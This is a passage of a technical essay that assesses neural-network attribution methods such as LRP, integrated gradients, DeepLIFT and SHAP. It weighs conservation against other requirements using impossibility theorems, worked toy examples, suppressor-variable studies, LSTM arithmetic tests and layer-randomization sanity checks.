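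Where inputs interact in this sense, no LRP propagation rule can match the effect of removing every set of inputs, because no list of N numbers can. The same limit applies to leave-one-out scores, which need not conserve anything, so it is hardly an argument against conservation in particular. Anyone who wants attributions to match removals has to choose which removals matter. Completeness requires a match only for the removal of all inputs at once, which people seldom ask about.

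### Correlations on trained networks

Ancona and colleagues then measured how close each method comes. For each n from 1 to about 80% of the inputs, they drew 100 random sets of n inputs from a sample and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual drop in output. They averaged this correlation over 1,000 samples per dataset. They tested two handwritten-digit networks with four activation functions each, two larger image classifiers, and two networks that classify the sentiment of film reviews.

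The correlation for leave-one-out scores was necessarily perfect at n = 1 and fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT behaved almost identically, except on a recurrent network that multiplies activations, where DeepLIFT is no longer complete. Epsilon-LRP failed with softplus units as well as the sigmoid units discussed earlier. On a very shallow sentiment network, all methods agreed and the correlation was maximal for almost every n, which suggests that each word contributed independently. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect.

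A digit classifier with sigmoid units shows how the choice of n matters in practice. Removing the pixels that leave-one-out ranked highest had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels, the ranking from integrated gradients did. The pixels ranked highest by leave-one-out mattered individually, while those ranked highest by integrated gradients mattered as a group.

These curves do not measure conservation, however. For a fixed n, multiplying all attributions by a positive number or adding the same constant to each does not change the correlation, yet adding a constant can bring any map to the correct total. At n = N, where completeness would matter, there is only one set, so there is no correlation to compute.

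### Inferring how the model behaves nearby

People often use attributions to answer "what if" questions. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of complete methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

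The theorem concerns a hypothesis test. Suppose a user knows that a model's output either rises or falls as feature j increases near x, and has to decide which using only the attribution and, optionally, a coin toss. The test's *specificity* is the lowest probability of answering "rising" across all models whose output rises, and its *sensitivity* is the lowest probability of answering "falling" across all models whose output falls. A user who ignores the attribution and answers "falling" with probability τ gets a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which sum to 1. The theorem states that with a complete and linear attribution, no test has a sum above 1.

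*Linear* here means only that if the model is a sum of one-variable functions, f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), then feature j must receive the attribution that fⱼ would receive on its own. Integrated gradients satisfies this, as does SHAP, which uses the Shapley value to average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of x that the user asks about, and that the class of models includes piecewise-linear functions that bend outside that neighbourhood. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

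The proof keeps the model fixed near x and changes it elsewhere. Linearity reduces the problem to a single function fⱼ, and completeness requires its attribution to equal fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ), where x′ is the baseline. Behaviour near x determines the first term, but the second can take any value because the function can rise or fall between there and the baseline. So there is always a model that rises near x and one that falls near x with the same attribution. The user has to treat them alike, so raising the probability of a correct answer on one lowers it by the same amount on the other.

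Three small ReLU networks with one input t illustrate this. Each outputs 0 at the baseline t = 0 and 1 at t = 2:

| Network | Slope at t = 2 | Complete attribution | Basic LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(t − 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 ReLU(t) − 3 ReLU(t − 1) | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Every complete attribution gives t the value 1 in all three networks, although increasing t would raise the first output, leave the second unchanged and lower the third. Basic LRP does not conserve relevance here because of the biases, so its totals are wrong for all three networks. But the value it gives t is twice the slope, which distinguishes all three.

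### Which versions of LRP the theorem covers

The theorem assumes that an attribution depends only on the function the model computes, the input and a baseline. LRP has no explicit baseline, and many of its rules depend on the network's structure, so whether the theorem applies depends on the rule.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not cover the basic rule in ReLU networks, or epsilon-LRP with ε close to zero. The basic rule is generally not complete when the network has biases. Without biases, it is complete with an all-zero baseline, but the output then grows in proportion along the line from zero to x. The proof needs a model whose slope can change along that line. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature in a small enough neighbourhood. Since basic LRP equals gradient times input, dividing a feature's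 relevance by its nonzero input recovers that gradient.

Versions of LRP that conserve the score exactly despite biases conflict with the theorem's linearity condition, because they conserve f(x) rather than f(x) − f(x′). For example, the constant function 3 can be split into f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 0, or into f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 3. A linear attribution that conserved f(x) would have to give x₁ a relevance of 3 under the first split and 0 under the second split of the same function. Using a baseline avoids this conflict because the constant cancels.

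Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to these versions, but its construction is still a problem for them. In a network with one input, conservation forces that input to receive the whole score, so every exactly conserving rule assigns 1 in all three rows of the table. The same happens in a larger network if one of these functions has its own branch, the output is the sum of the branches, and the rule divides relevance among the branches in proportion to their contributions. Both the basic rule with biases dropped from the denominator and DeepLIFT divide relevance this way. DeepLIFT comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions because it also has a baseline.

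The positive-only rule violates linearity. In the earlier network with two cancelling hidden neurons, the output always equals x₁, yet the rule gave x₁ only 0.2 out of a total relevance of 2. The theorem therefore does not apply to the rule, but violating linearity in this way is hardly a strength. The rule also assigns 1 to all three networks in the table.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from its attributions. Sarpong and Commey misstate the theorem when they summarize it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata.

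In a related theorem, *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) proves that every qualitatively faithful attribution for a differentiable classifier is equivalent to scoring features by their gradients. Such results depend on defining faithfulness as predicting the effect of changes to the input. Ancona and colleagues illustrate a different question with a model that predicts a person's capital as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ from investments of $100,000 and $1,000. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second investment, while the contributions, $105,000 and $10,000, show that most of the capital came from the first. A conserving attribution is a natural way to explain where the capital came from, but it causes problems when someone uses it to decide where to invest next.

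### Worst cases and typical models

One objection to the theorem is that specificity and sensitivity both depend on the worst model in the class. Nobody trains a network so that its output changes between the input and the baseline in a way that misleads attribution methods, so a method could fail the theorem's test and still work on nearly every network in use.

Bilodeau and colleagues respond first with an average-case result for the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, where n is at least 2 and a comes from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the baseline distribution lies between ½ and 1, the sign of a complete attribution differs from the sign of the slope with a probability between 25% and 50%. However, their proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baseline averages zero. With n = 2 and a fixed baseline of 0.8, which satisfies the stated condition,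 the signs differ only about 2% of the time. Sign mismatches can therefore be common even in a very simple family of functions, but their frequency depends heavily on the baseline.

Their experiments are more informative. They used five standard tabular datasets (on wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks and drew 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. The two tasks were to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

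Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. On tabular data, three methods that are not complete sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input). On images, all the methods were comparable to guessing, so completeness can't fully explain the poor results there. The experiments did not include LRP.

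The first task also seems unfair to the complete methods. It treats an attribution above some threshold as a prediction that raising the feature helps. For the linear model 2t at t = −1 with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assigns −2 because t lies below the baseline, even though raising t raises the output. In the tabular experiments, zero was the average of each feature, so many values lay below it. SHAP has the same problem because it compares each value with the data. A user could correct the sign by dividing each attribution by the feature's value minus its baseline. The sign problem probably explains part of the poor result, and perhaps also why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum. It does not explain the failures on the second task, which ignored signs.

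The worst-case objection therefore has some merit, but less than it first appears. The theorem relies on the model's behaviour between the input and the baseline. For images, the baseline is often a black picture unlike anything in the training data, so training probably does little to control what the network computes between the two.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing directly whether a feature matters, by changing it and running the model again. If the output can only change at a limited rate, any notable effect extends over a range of feature values, and enough random queries to the model will find it. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels. If changing those pixels by 5% can shift the output by more than 1%, roughly 20,000 evaluations would detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

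The computation required grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this method can't examine every combination of pixels in a photograph. It suits specific questions about a few features. A heatmap can still help to choose those features, since the query then tests the heatmap's suggestion independently.

### Slopes and totals

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function, f(x) = w·x + b, within each one. Srinivas and Fleuret call an attribution *weakly dependent* on the input if it depends only on w and b, and so stays the same throughout a region. This property is desirable because the network responds to changes in the input in the same way everywhere in the region.

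An attribution that sums to f(x) generally cannot also be weakly dependent, because a weakly dependent map is constant within each linear region, while f(x) generally varies there. Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result using a looser definition of completeness, which only requires that some formula recover f(x) from the map and the input together. Under this definition, the gradient w is complete for a network without biases, because f(x) = w·x. They show that even so, no map with one number per input feature can be both complete and weakly dependent for piecewise-linear functions in general.

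The proof relies on counting parameters. With D inputs, a linear function has D weights and a bias b, but the map has only D numbers, so two different functions must have the same map. No formula could then recover both functions' outputs from that map throughout the region. This argument needs the map to vary continuously with the weights and the bias, an assumption the paper leaves out. Without it, a method could encode b in the map by interleaving its digits with those of the first weight, though no practical method does anything like that.

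For LRP, the conflict arises from the biases. Under the basic rule, dividing each relevance by its input gives w, which is weakly dependent, but the relevances sum to the output without the bias contribution. Spreading the bias over the inputs restores the full sum but loses weak dependence. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 4, an even spread gives relevances of 5 and 3 at (1, 1), and 14 and 6 at (4, 4). The ratio between the relevances changes even though x₁ has three times the effect of x₂ per unit at both points.

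Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The table compares integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline with gradient times input at three points where both inputs are above 1.

| Point | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 and 3.5 | 4.5 and 1.5 | 6 |
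| (2, 2) | 4 and 4 | 6 and 2 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 10 and 6 | 12 and 4 | 16 |

Across the three points, integrated gradients ranks x₂ first, then ties the inputs, then ranks x₁ first, because the fraction of the straight path from the baseline that lies in each region changes. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive, since x₁ has the larger effect at all three points. Gradient times input also sums to the output here, but it keeps the attributions at a ratio of 3 to 1. Both linear pieces lack a constant term, so attributions in this example can sum to the output and still reflect the slopes. The example shows a weakness of integrated gradients, and the conflict in the theorem arises only when there are biases.

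### Networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance, meaning they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. They consider this a defect because training from a different random starting point, for instance, can produce different weights for the same function, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which weights training produced.

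Their argument rests on the chain rule. The derivative of an output f with respect to an input g is the same whether computed directly or through an intermediate quantity h, so gradients don't depend on the internal steps. DeepLIFT and LRP replace derivatives with ratios of finite changes, and they say the chain rule fails for these ratios in general. The inequality they print for this is wrong, because with one intermediate quantity, the change in h appears in both a numerator and a denominator and cancels. But the rule can fail when several quantities feed a nonlinearity and the method has to divide the change among them.

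The following two networks compute the same function for all non-negative inputs. At (5, 1), both output 3.

| Attribution | ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) | ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 5 and −1 | 5 and −1 | 4 |
| LRP with biases dropped from the denominator | 3.75 and −0.75 | 4 and −1 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT, all-zero baseline | 3.75 and −0.75 | 4 and −1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 3.75 and −0.75 | 3.75 and −0.75 | 3 |

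Dropping the biases from LRP's denominator makes the attributions sum to the output again, but they then depend on where in the network the bias of −1 sits. Basic LRP gives both networks the same attributions, though these don't sum to the output. It gives the same attributions to any two ReLU networks that compute the same function, wherever the gradient exists, because it equals gradient times input there.

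The objection to LRP is therefore too broad. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* both repeat it for LRP as a whole, even though the second paper lists gradient times input as a separate method. The objection does apply to the positive-only rule, and the example with three factors showed that it also applies to the rule for products of activations.

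*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) shows that the positive-only rule can fail badly on VGG19, an image classifier. The experiment arranges images in a grid and connects each classification head to only one cell, so the other cells cannot affect its score. Adding one linear layer leaves the function unchanged but makes the rule move nearly all relevance to the disconnected cells. The layer was designed to cause this failure, so the result does not show how the rule usually behaves.

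Sundararajan and colleagues also cite a theorem from economics that only *path methods* always satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and the requirement that an unused input receive zero. Path methods add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input. A complete version of LRP that is not a path method must therefore violate at least one of the other three conditions. The positive-only rule violates all three on the network with two cancelling neurons.

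### What deep Taylor decomposition leaves open

Deep Taylor decomposition uses a root point to divide a neuron's relevance, and Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that a Taylor decomposition leaves the choice of root point open.

The earlier neuron, with inputs a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 4, weights 3 and −1, and a value of 2, shows how much freedom this leaves. Raising a₂ from 4 to 6 lowers the value to zero, so (2, 6) is a root point. Only a₂ moved, so it receives the entire relevance of 2, even though it lowers the neuron's value. More generally, if no weight is zero, any set of shares that sums to one can be obtained by choosing a direction that moves each input in proportion to its share divided by its weight. Some of these directions require negative activations, which are impossible after a ReLU, but the direction in the example keeps both inputs non-negative.

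With several layers, the theory also does not limit how root points move with the input, a freedom that Sixt and Landgraf criticize. Suppose a hidden neuron with activation h feeds the output with weight 1 and has root point h̃. Its relevance is h − h̃, and the next step down uses the derivative of that relevance, 1 − dh̃/dh. This derivative is 1 if the root point stays fixed, but −2 if the root point moves by 3 for every unit that h moves. If the root points below are the same in both cases, every relevance the neuron passes down in the second case is −2 times its value in the first.

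Requiring each neuron to conserve its relevance cancels this factor but leaves the choice of direction open. Fixing all root points reduces the method to a form of gradient times input. Sixt and Landgraf point out that this undercuts the method's purpose, since Montavon and colleagues wanted something more stable than the gradient.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer cannot enlarge the region where root points may lie. One motive for working this way was that a deep network's linear regions are tiny, which leaves little room for a root point near the input. Sixt and Landgraf also reject the suggestion that non-positive biases make the all-zero input a valid root. With biases of −1, the network outputs 0 everywhere near the all-zero input, so any input with a nonzero output lies in a different linear region.

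### Conservation alongside other requirements

Defenders of conservation can answer that it is one requirement among several. They usually pair it with *continuity*, meaning that nearly identical inputs should receive nearly identical explanations, and with implementation invariance. Conservation excludes explanations that the other two requirements allow, such as a map that assigns zero to every input.

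Completeness also guarantees that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution, as Sundararajan and colleagues require. Basic LRP violates this requirement on the second network in the earlier table, ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1), where it assigns 0 to t but a complete attribution must assign 1. But if several features differ from the baseline, completeness ensures only that at least one of them receives a nonzero value, as Sarpong and Commey note.

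Rules that all conserve relevance can differ in whether their attributions vary continuously with the input. The function max(x₁, x₂) is a good test because its gradient jumps where the inputs are equal. For non-negative inputs, one network computes it as half the sum of ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and another computes it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). All the attributions below sum to the output of 2.01.

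| Attribution | At (2.01, 2) | At (2, 2.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, either network | 2.01 and 0 | 0 and 2.01 |
| Positive-only rule, first network | 1.01 and 1 | 1 and 1.01 |
| Positive-only rule, second network | 0.01 and 2 | 0 and 2.01 |
| Score spread evenly | 1.005 and 1.005 | 1.005 and 1.005 |

A barely visible change to the input reverses the basic rule's explanation, while the positive-only rule's explanation changes smoothly on both networks. This supports combining the requirements, since a user comparing two similar photographs would reasonably prefer the smoother rule. But the positive-only rule gives the two networks very different attributions, so it violates implementation invariance.

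The last row, which divides the score equally among the inputs, passes all three tests. Its attributions sum to the score, vary continuously wherever the score does, and depend only on the function. But they don't show which input mattered, so conservation, continuity and implementation invariance together don't guarantee faithfulness. Requiring that unused inputs receive zero would rule out the equal split for other functions, but not for this one, because both inputs can affect the output.

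None of this is a reason to score faithfulness by checking the sum. Sarpong and Commey observe that completeness is a theorem about a method rather than a hypothesis about a particular dataset or architecture. Any complete method would therefore get a perfect score on every network, including one with random weights. The even split would too, whenever the network outputs zero for the baseline. The check is still useful for finding errors in software or in a numerical approximation.

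## Tests on tasks where the right answer is known

All conserving rules pass the sum check, so testing their attributions requires independent knowledge of what those attributions should be. In some experiments, the task is simple enough that the experimenters know how much each input matters. In others, they know only a property that a correct attribution must have, such as changing when they scramble the layers that determine the decision.

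### Arithmetic with an LSTM

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* tests LRP on long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one step at a time and store information in memory cells. An LSTM controls what enters and leaves a cell by multiplying a *signal* s by a *gate* g, a number between 0 and 1. As with the products in Transformers, LRP needs a separate rule to divide the product's relevance R between the signal and the gate. The paper compares four such rules, and the last column applies each to g = 0.9 and s = −0.8, assuming that R equals the product, −0.72.

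| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example (gate, signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | R | 0 and −0.72 |
| Equal split | R/2 | R/2 | −0.36 and −0.36 |
| Proportional | R · g/(g + s) | R · s/(g + s) | −6.48 and 5.76 |
| Absolute | R · abs(g)/(abs(g) + abs(s)) | R · abs(s)/(abs(g) + abs(s)) | −0.38 and −0.34 |

All four rules conserve relevance at the multiplication. The proportional rule can still produce very large messages, because g and s may nearly cancel. When Arras and colleagues applied the rules to film reviews, this rule needed a stabilizer of 0.2, while 0.001 was enough for the others.

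In the arithmetic task, each step of the sequence carries one random number in one of two channels. Only one channel matters, and exactly two steps use it. The network has to add those two numbers, or subtract the later one from the earlier one, and ignore the rest. If the earlier number is 0.9 and the later one is 0.6, the correct attribution for subtraction is 0.9 and −0.6 at their steps and zero at all others. The experimenters trained 50 LSTMs per task, each with a single memory cell, on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. The networks' mean squared error stayed below 0.0001, so they had practically solved the task.

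Arras and colleagues left out the output layer's bias because they wanted to explain the full output, and none of the methods assigns the bias's share to the inputs. The network's 17 parameters still include four biases, one for the signal and one for each of three gates. The stabilizer was set to zero for this task, but these biases still absorb relevance. Signal-take-all sends no relevance into the gates, but a rule that does can lose some of it to a gate's bias, even when it conserves relevance at the multiplication.

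The next table gives the correlation between each relevant number and the relevance at its step, averaged over the 50 networks. It also gives the share of total absolute relevance that fell on the two steps that matter. Spreading relevance evenly would put about 15% there.

| Method | Addition: correlations | Addition: share | Subtraction: correlations | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
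| Correct answer | 1 and 1 | 100% | 1 and −1 | 100% |
| Signal-take-all | 1.000 and 1.000 | 99.95% | 0.985 and −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Equal split | 0.290 and 0.515 | 54% | 0.077 and −0.289 | 42% |
| Absolute | 0.070 and 0.124 | 18% | 0.012 and −0.230 | 15% |
| Proportional | 0.008 and 0.101 | 18% | 0.031 and −0.084 | 15% |
| Gradient times input | 1.000 and 1.000 | 99.7% | 0.979 and −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Leave-one-out | 1.000 and 1.000 | 99.8% | 0.990 and −0.690 | 25% |

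Only one of the four rules recovers the answer. The proportional and absolute rules put barely more relevance on the right steps than an even spread would. This is probably because a gate must take in the numbers at every step to block the wrong ones, so relevance that enters the gates flows to steps the output doesn't depend on.

The paper also reports the mean squared gap between the output and the combined relevance of the two steps. For addition, the gap is 0.000002 under signal-take-all and between 1.1 and 1.3 under the other three rules. Those three rules do about as badly as an attribution that gives both steps zero relevance, which would have a gap of about 1.17 because the numbers lie between 0.5 and 1 in absolute value. Their gaps for subtraction are only 0.04 to 0.05, but zero relevance would also score about 0.04 there. The gap reflects more than conservation, since relevance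 at the wrong steps increases it just as relevance lost to a bias does.

Gradient times input does about as well as signal-take-all, although nothing in its definition makes it sum to the output. Leave-one-out scores fail on subtraction. The paper's explanation is that the networks were trained only on sequences with two relevant numbers and become unreliable when one is missing. The scores still correctly describe how the output changes when someone blanks a step, but they don't match the arithmetic that the network does almost perfectly on normal sequences.

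The rules ranked similarly on a larger LSTM that classifies film reviews. The experimenters deleted up to three words per sentence, most relevant first, and scaled the loss of accuracy so that deleting words at random gave 0 and deleting them in order of their leave-one-out scores (measured in probabilities) gave 100. Signal-take-all scored 97, gradient times input 66, and the other three rules between −3 and 15. So the toy result doesn't seem to depend on the model having only one memory cell.

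### When the gate carries the information

Signal-take-all assumes that gates control the flow of information without carrying any themselves. Arras and colleagues report that its results on the arithmetic task get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells, and they suspect that the gates then store some of the numbers.

They also describe a game in which the assumption fails. An agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, but a coin earns a reward only if the agent has already picked up a moneybag. An LSTM reads the whole game and predicts the total reward. The LSTM learned to store the moneybag event and use it to open an input gate, so that it counts later coins.

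Signal-take-all gives relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag, even though the reward would have been zero without the moneybag. The equal split and the proportional rule don't quite conserve relevance, because a small amount stays in the LSTM cell. But they explain the reward better here, since both give relevance to the moneybag.

This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic results because the chapter shows individual games and no error rates. The LSTM was also nonstandard, with a signal that could not be negative and no forget or output gates, which may partly explain why the ranking reversed. But the example shows that the right rule for a product depends on what the network uses its gates for, even though all four rules conserve relevance at the multiplication.

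### A linear model that subtracts noise

The LSTM rules fail because they send relevance to the wrong steps. In a simpler example, it is less clear which inputs would be wrong. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, consider data with two inputs, where the first is a signal plus noise and the second is the same noise alone. A linear model can recover the signal perfectly by subtracting the second input from the first, y = x₁ − x₂.

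With a signal of 3 and noise of 2, the inputs are x = (5, 2) and the output is 3. LRP assigns relevances of 5 and −2, which sum to 3. The second input contains no signal but receives two sevenths of the total absolute relevance. If the noise were 200, the relevances would be 203 and −200, and the sum would still be 3.

Splitting each input into signal and noise shows why the sum can't reveal the problem. The signal contributes 3 through the first input and nothing through the second. The noise contributes 2 through the first and −2 through the second. The network's weights make the noise always cancel in the output, and therefore in the total relevance, but it remains in each input's share.

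Kindermans and colleagues take the correct attribution to be the weights multiplied by the signal alone, which gives 3 for one input and 0 for the other. The table compares this with the results of three LRP rules for noise of 2 and −2. The signal is 3 in both cases, and every attribution sums to 3.

| Attribution | x = (5, 2) | x = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 5 and −2 | 1 and 2 |
| Positive-only rule | 3 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
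| Squared-weight rule | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Weights times signal | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 5 and −2 | 1 and 2 |

The positive-only rule looks right in the first column only because the noise happened to be positive. In the second column, both the basic rule and the positive-only rule assign twice as much relevance to the pure noise input as to the input with the signal.

The basic rule matches the leave-one-out scores in both columns, so it seems faithful here if faithfulness means describing how the output depends on the inputs. Kindermans and colleagues still conclude that LRP does not produce the theoretically correct explanation for a linear model. They are asking where the signal is in the input, and a network's weights don't contain that information.

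Suppose the same model computes a company's profit from revenue of 5 and costs of 2. The weights, inputs and output are unchanged, but −2 is now a good answer for the second input, because costs lower profit. No rule that depends only on the network and the input can return 3 and 0 in the earlier case and 5 and −2 in this one.

Kindermans and colleagues therefore propose PatternAttribution, which estimates the signal from training data by measuring how each input varies with the output. In the noise example, the second input doesn't vary with the output, so it receives zero. They also checked every neuron of VGG-16 and found that a direction learned from data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the direction of its weights did. They infer that much of what the network's neurons do is cancel distracting components. If so, the two-input example is less contrived than it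 looks, though the evidence is indirect.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input like x₂ a *suppressor variable*. It has no statistical relation to the target, but a model predicts better with it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the prediction might wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

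They tested this on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers, which reached nearly perfect accuracy at the strongest signal level.

Two versions of LRP, the basic rule and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, gave substantial relevance to the upper right corner, which contains only distractor, and much less to the lower left corner, which contains only signal. The classifier evidently used the upper right to cancel the distractor in the upper left. Both rules separated class-related pixels from the rest moderately well, while PatternAttribution did so almost perfectly. The scoring used only the ranking of absolute relevances, so total relevance did not affect the scores.

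Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the two-input case exactly. The first input contains the class, coded as 1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation s₁. The second contains only noise, with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have correlation c. The weights of the best possible classifier then satisfy

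w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, this ratio is −1.01, so the uninformative input gets slightly more weight than the informative one. The paper notes that the ratio can exceed two, so looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem. The classifier has no bias, so the basic rule conserves its output exactly, yet it assigns the second input a relevance of w₂x₂. SHAP gives the same values if it treats the features as independent.

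A sum check can catch errors such as the one in the paper's formula for integrated gradients, which makes the attributions depend on the squares of the inputs. With weights 1 and −1, a zero baseline and the input (5, 2), that formula would give 12.5 and −2, which sum to 10.5, although the output is 3. The correct values are 5 and −2. The paper's conclusion that the second input receives a nonzero attribution still holds.

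Wilming and colleagues also show that pixel flipping, the procedure behind most perturbation tests, rates the suppressor as important because removing it makes predictions worse. An LRP map would therefore score better on a perturbation test for assigning relevance to the suppressor, which is treated as an error in the experiment with artificial images. The four methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero importance all use statistics of the training data.

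### Wrong about the data or right about the model

The suppressor results can reasonably be read in two ways, depending on what "important" means, and the 2021 paper by Wilming and colleagues defines both senses. An input can be important because it influences the model's decision, which for a linear model means that its weight is not zero, or because it has a statistical relation to the target. In the noise example, both inputs are important in the first sense, but only x₁ is important in the second.

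LRP's heatmap correctly reflects the model, which does subtract x₂, but it is wrong about the data if someone reads it as showing where the class information is. Wilming and colleagues think that people usually read heatmaps this way, and argue that a method should therefore never mark an input unrelated to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor can change a model's output without affecting the real-world target, so an explanation that includes a suppressor can't guide an intervention.

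However, their definition excludes inputs that predict the target only in combination. Suppose two inputs are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability and the target is their product. Neither input alone has any statistical relation to the target, but together they determine it. Under the definition, an attribution that marked either one would be an error. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 analysis uses a one-variable definition and a linear model, and that interactions need further work. They also acknowledge that real suppressors rarely have exactly zero correlation with the target, and that the correct importance is unclear when the correlation isn't zero.

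Sarpong and Commey attribute failures of this kind to using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. That seems right for suppressors. LRP's relevances are useful to someone auditing a hospital's model, who would want to know that it uses the patient's sex. The same relevances would mislead someone studying the disease, even though their sum is correct.

This defence doesn't apply to the LSTM rules that failed the arithmetic tests. The networks' outputs matched the sum or difference of two numbers almost exactly, but the equal split still gave about half the relevance to numbers that the networks had learned to ignore.

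### Randomizing the later layers

Nobody knows the correct relevance map for an ordinary image classifier, but one can still test for a necessary property. Randomizing the weights in a network's later layers changes its scores, so the explanation of those scores should normally change too. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) applied this test to VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 images, randomizing the layers from the last back towards the input. They compared the maps from before and after randomization by structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images.

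Similarity scores for maps from the positive-only rule stayed close to 1 after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers. They were also close to 1 in a test that keeps the weights unchanged and compares the map for the correct class with the map for a random class.

This happens because the positive-only rule multiplies the relevances by a table of non-negative shares at every layer. A product of many such tables approaches *rank one*, so whatever relevances enter at the top, the same pattern comes out at the bottom, up to a scale factor.

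A small example has two neurons in every layer. The first upper neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second. The second upper neuron sends 40% to the first lower neuron and 60% to the second. We start with all the relevance on one neuron or the other.

| Layers passed | Start at the first neuron | Start at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
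| 1 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 |

The total is 1 in every row, but after five layers the map hardly shows where the relevance started. Once the pattern is fixed, the upper layers can change only the map's scale, and conservation sets that scale to the output score. Consistent with this, Sixt and colleagues found that randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, as one would expect when the new score is negative.

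Negative shares can prevent this. Suppose the first upper neuron sends 3 and −2 times its relevance to the two lower neurons, and the second sends −1 and 2 times its own. Each neuron's shares still sum to one, but the difference between the two starting points now quadruples at every layer. A rule can therefore conserve relevance while either losing information about what the upper layers computed or amplifying it until the map becomes noisy.

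The measurements are consistent with this. The basic rule and DeepLIFT didn't converge to a single pattern, but the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 did, despite its negative shares. Composites that use the basic rule near the output helped on VGG-16, but mostly by making coarse regions of the map brighter or darker. They didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, and some convolutional layers violate its conditions, so the argument that the weakness occurs in real networks depends on the measurements. Sixt and colleagues also accept that the weakness may not matter in some applications. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, for example, local low-level features already predict the disease, and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

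### The case against randomization tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had worked on the original LRP paper, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that such tests are a poor way to rank methods. They start from a conflict between two kinds of test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Several LRP variants did clearly better than gradient-based methods when the experimenters blurred the most relevant patches, but worse when they randomized the network.

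Part of their explanation is that noise does well in the randomization test. They prove that, excluding negative correlations, structural similarity is lowest on average between uncorrelated maps. A method that returned new random numbers each time would therefore score extremely well while explaining nothing. Gradient maps in deep networks are noisy, which helps them in this test.

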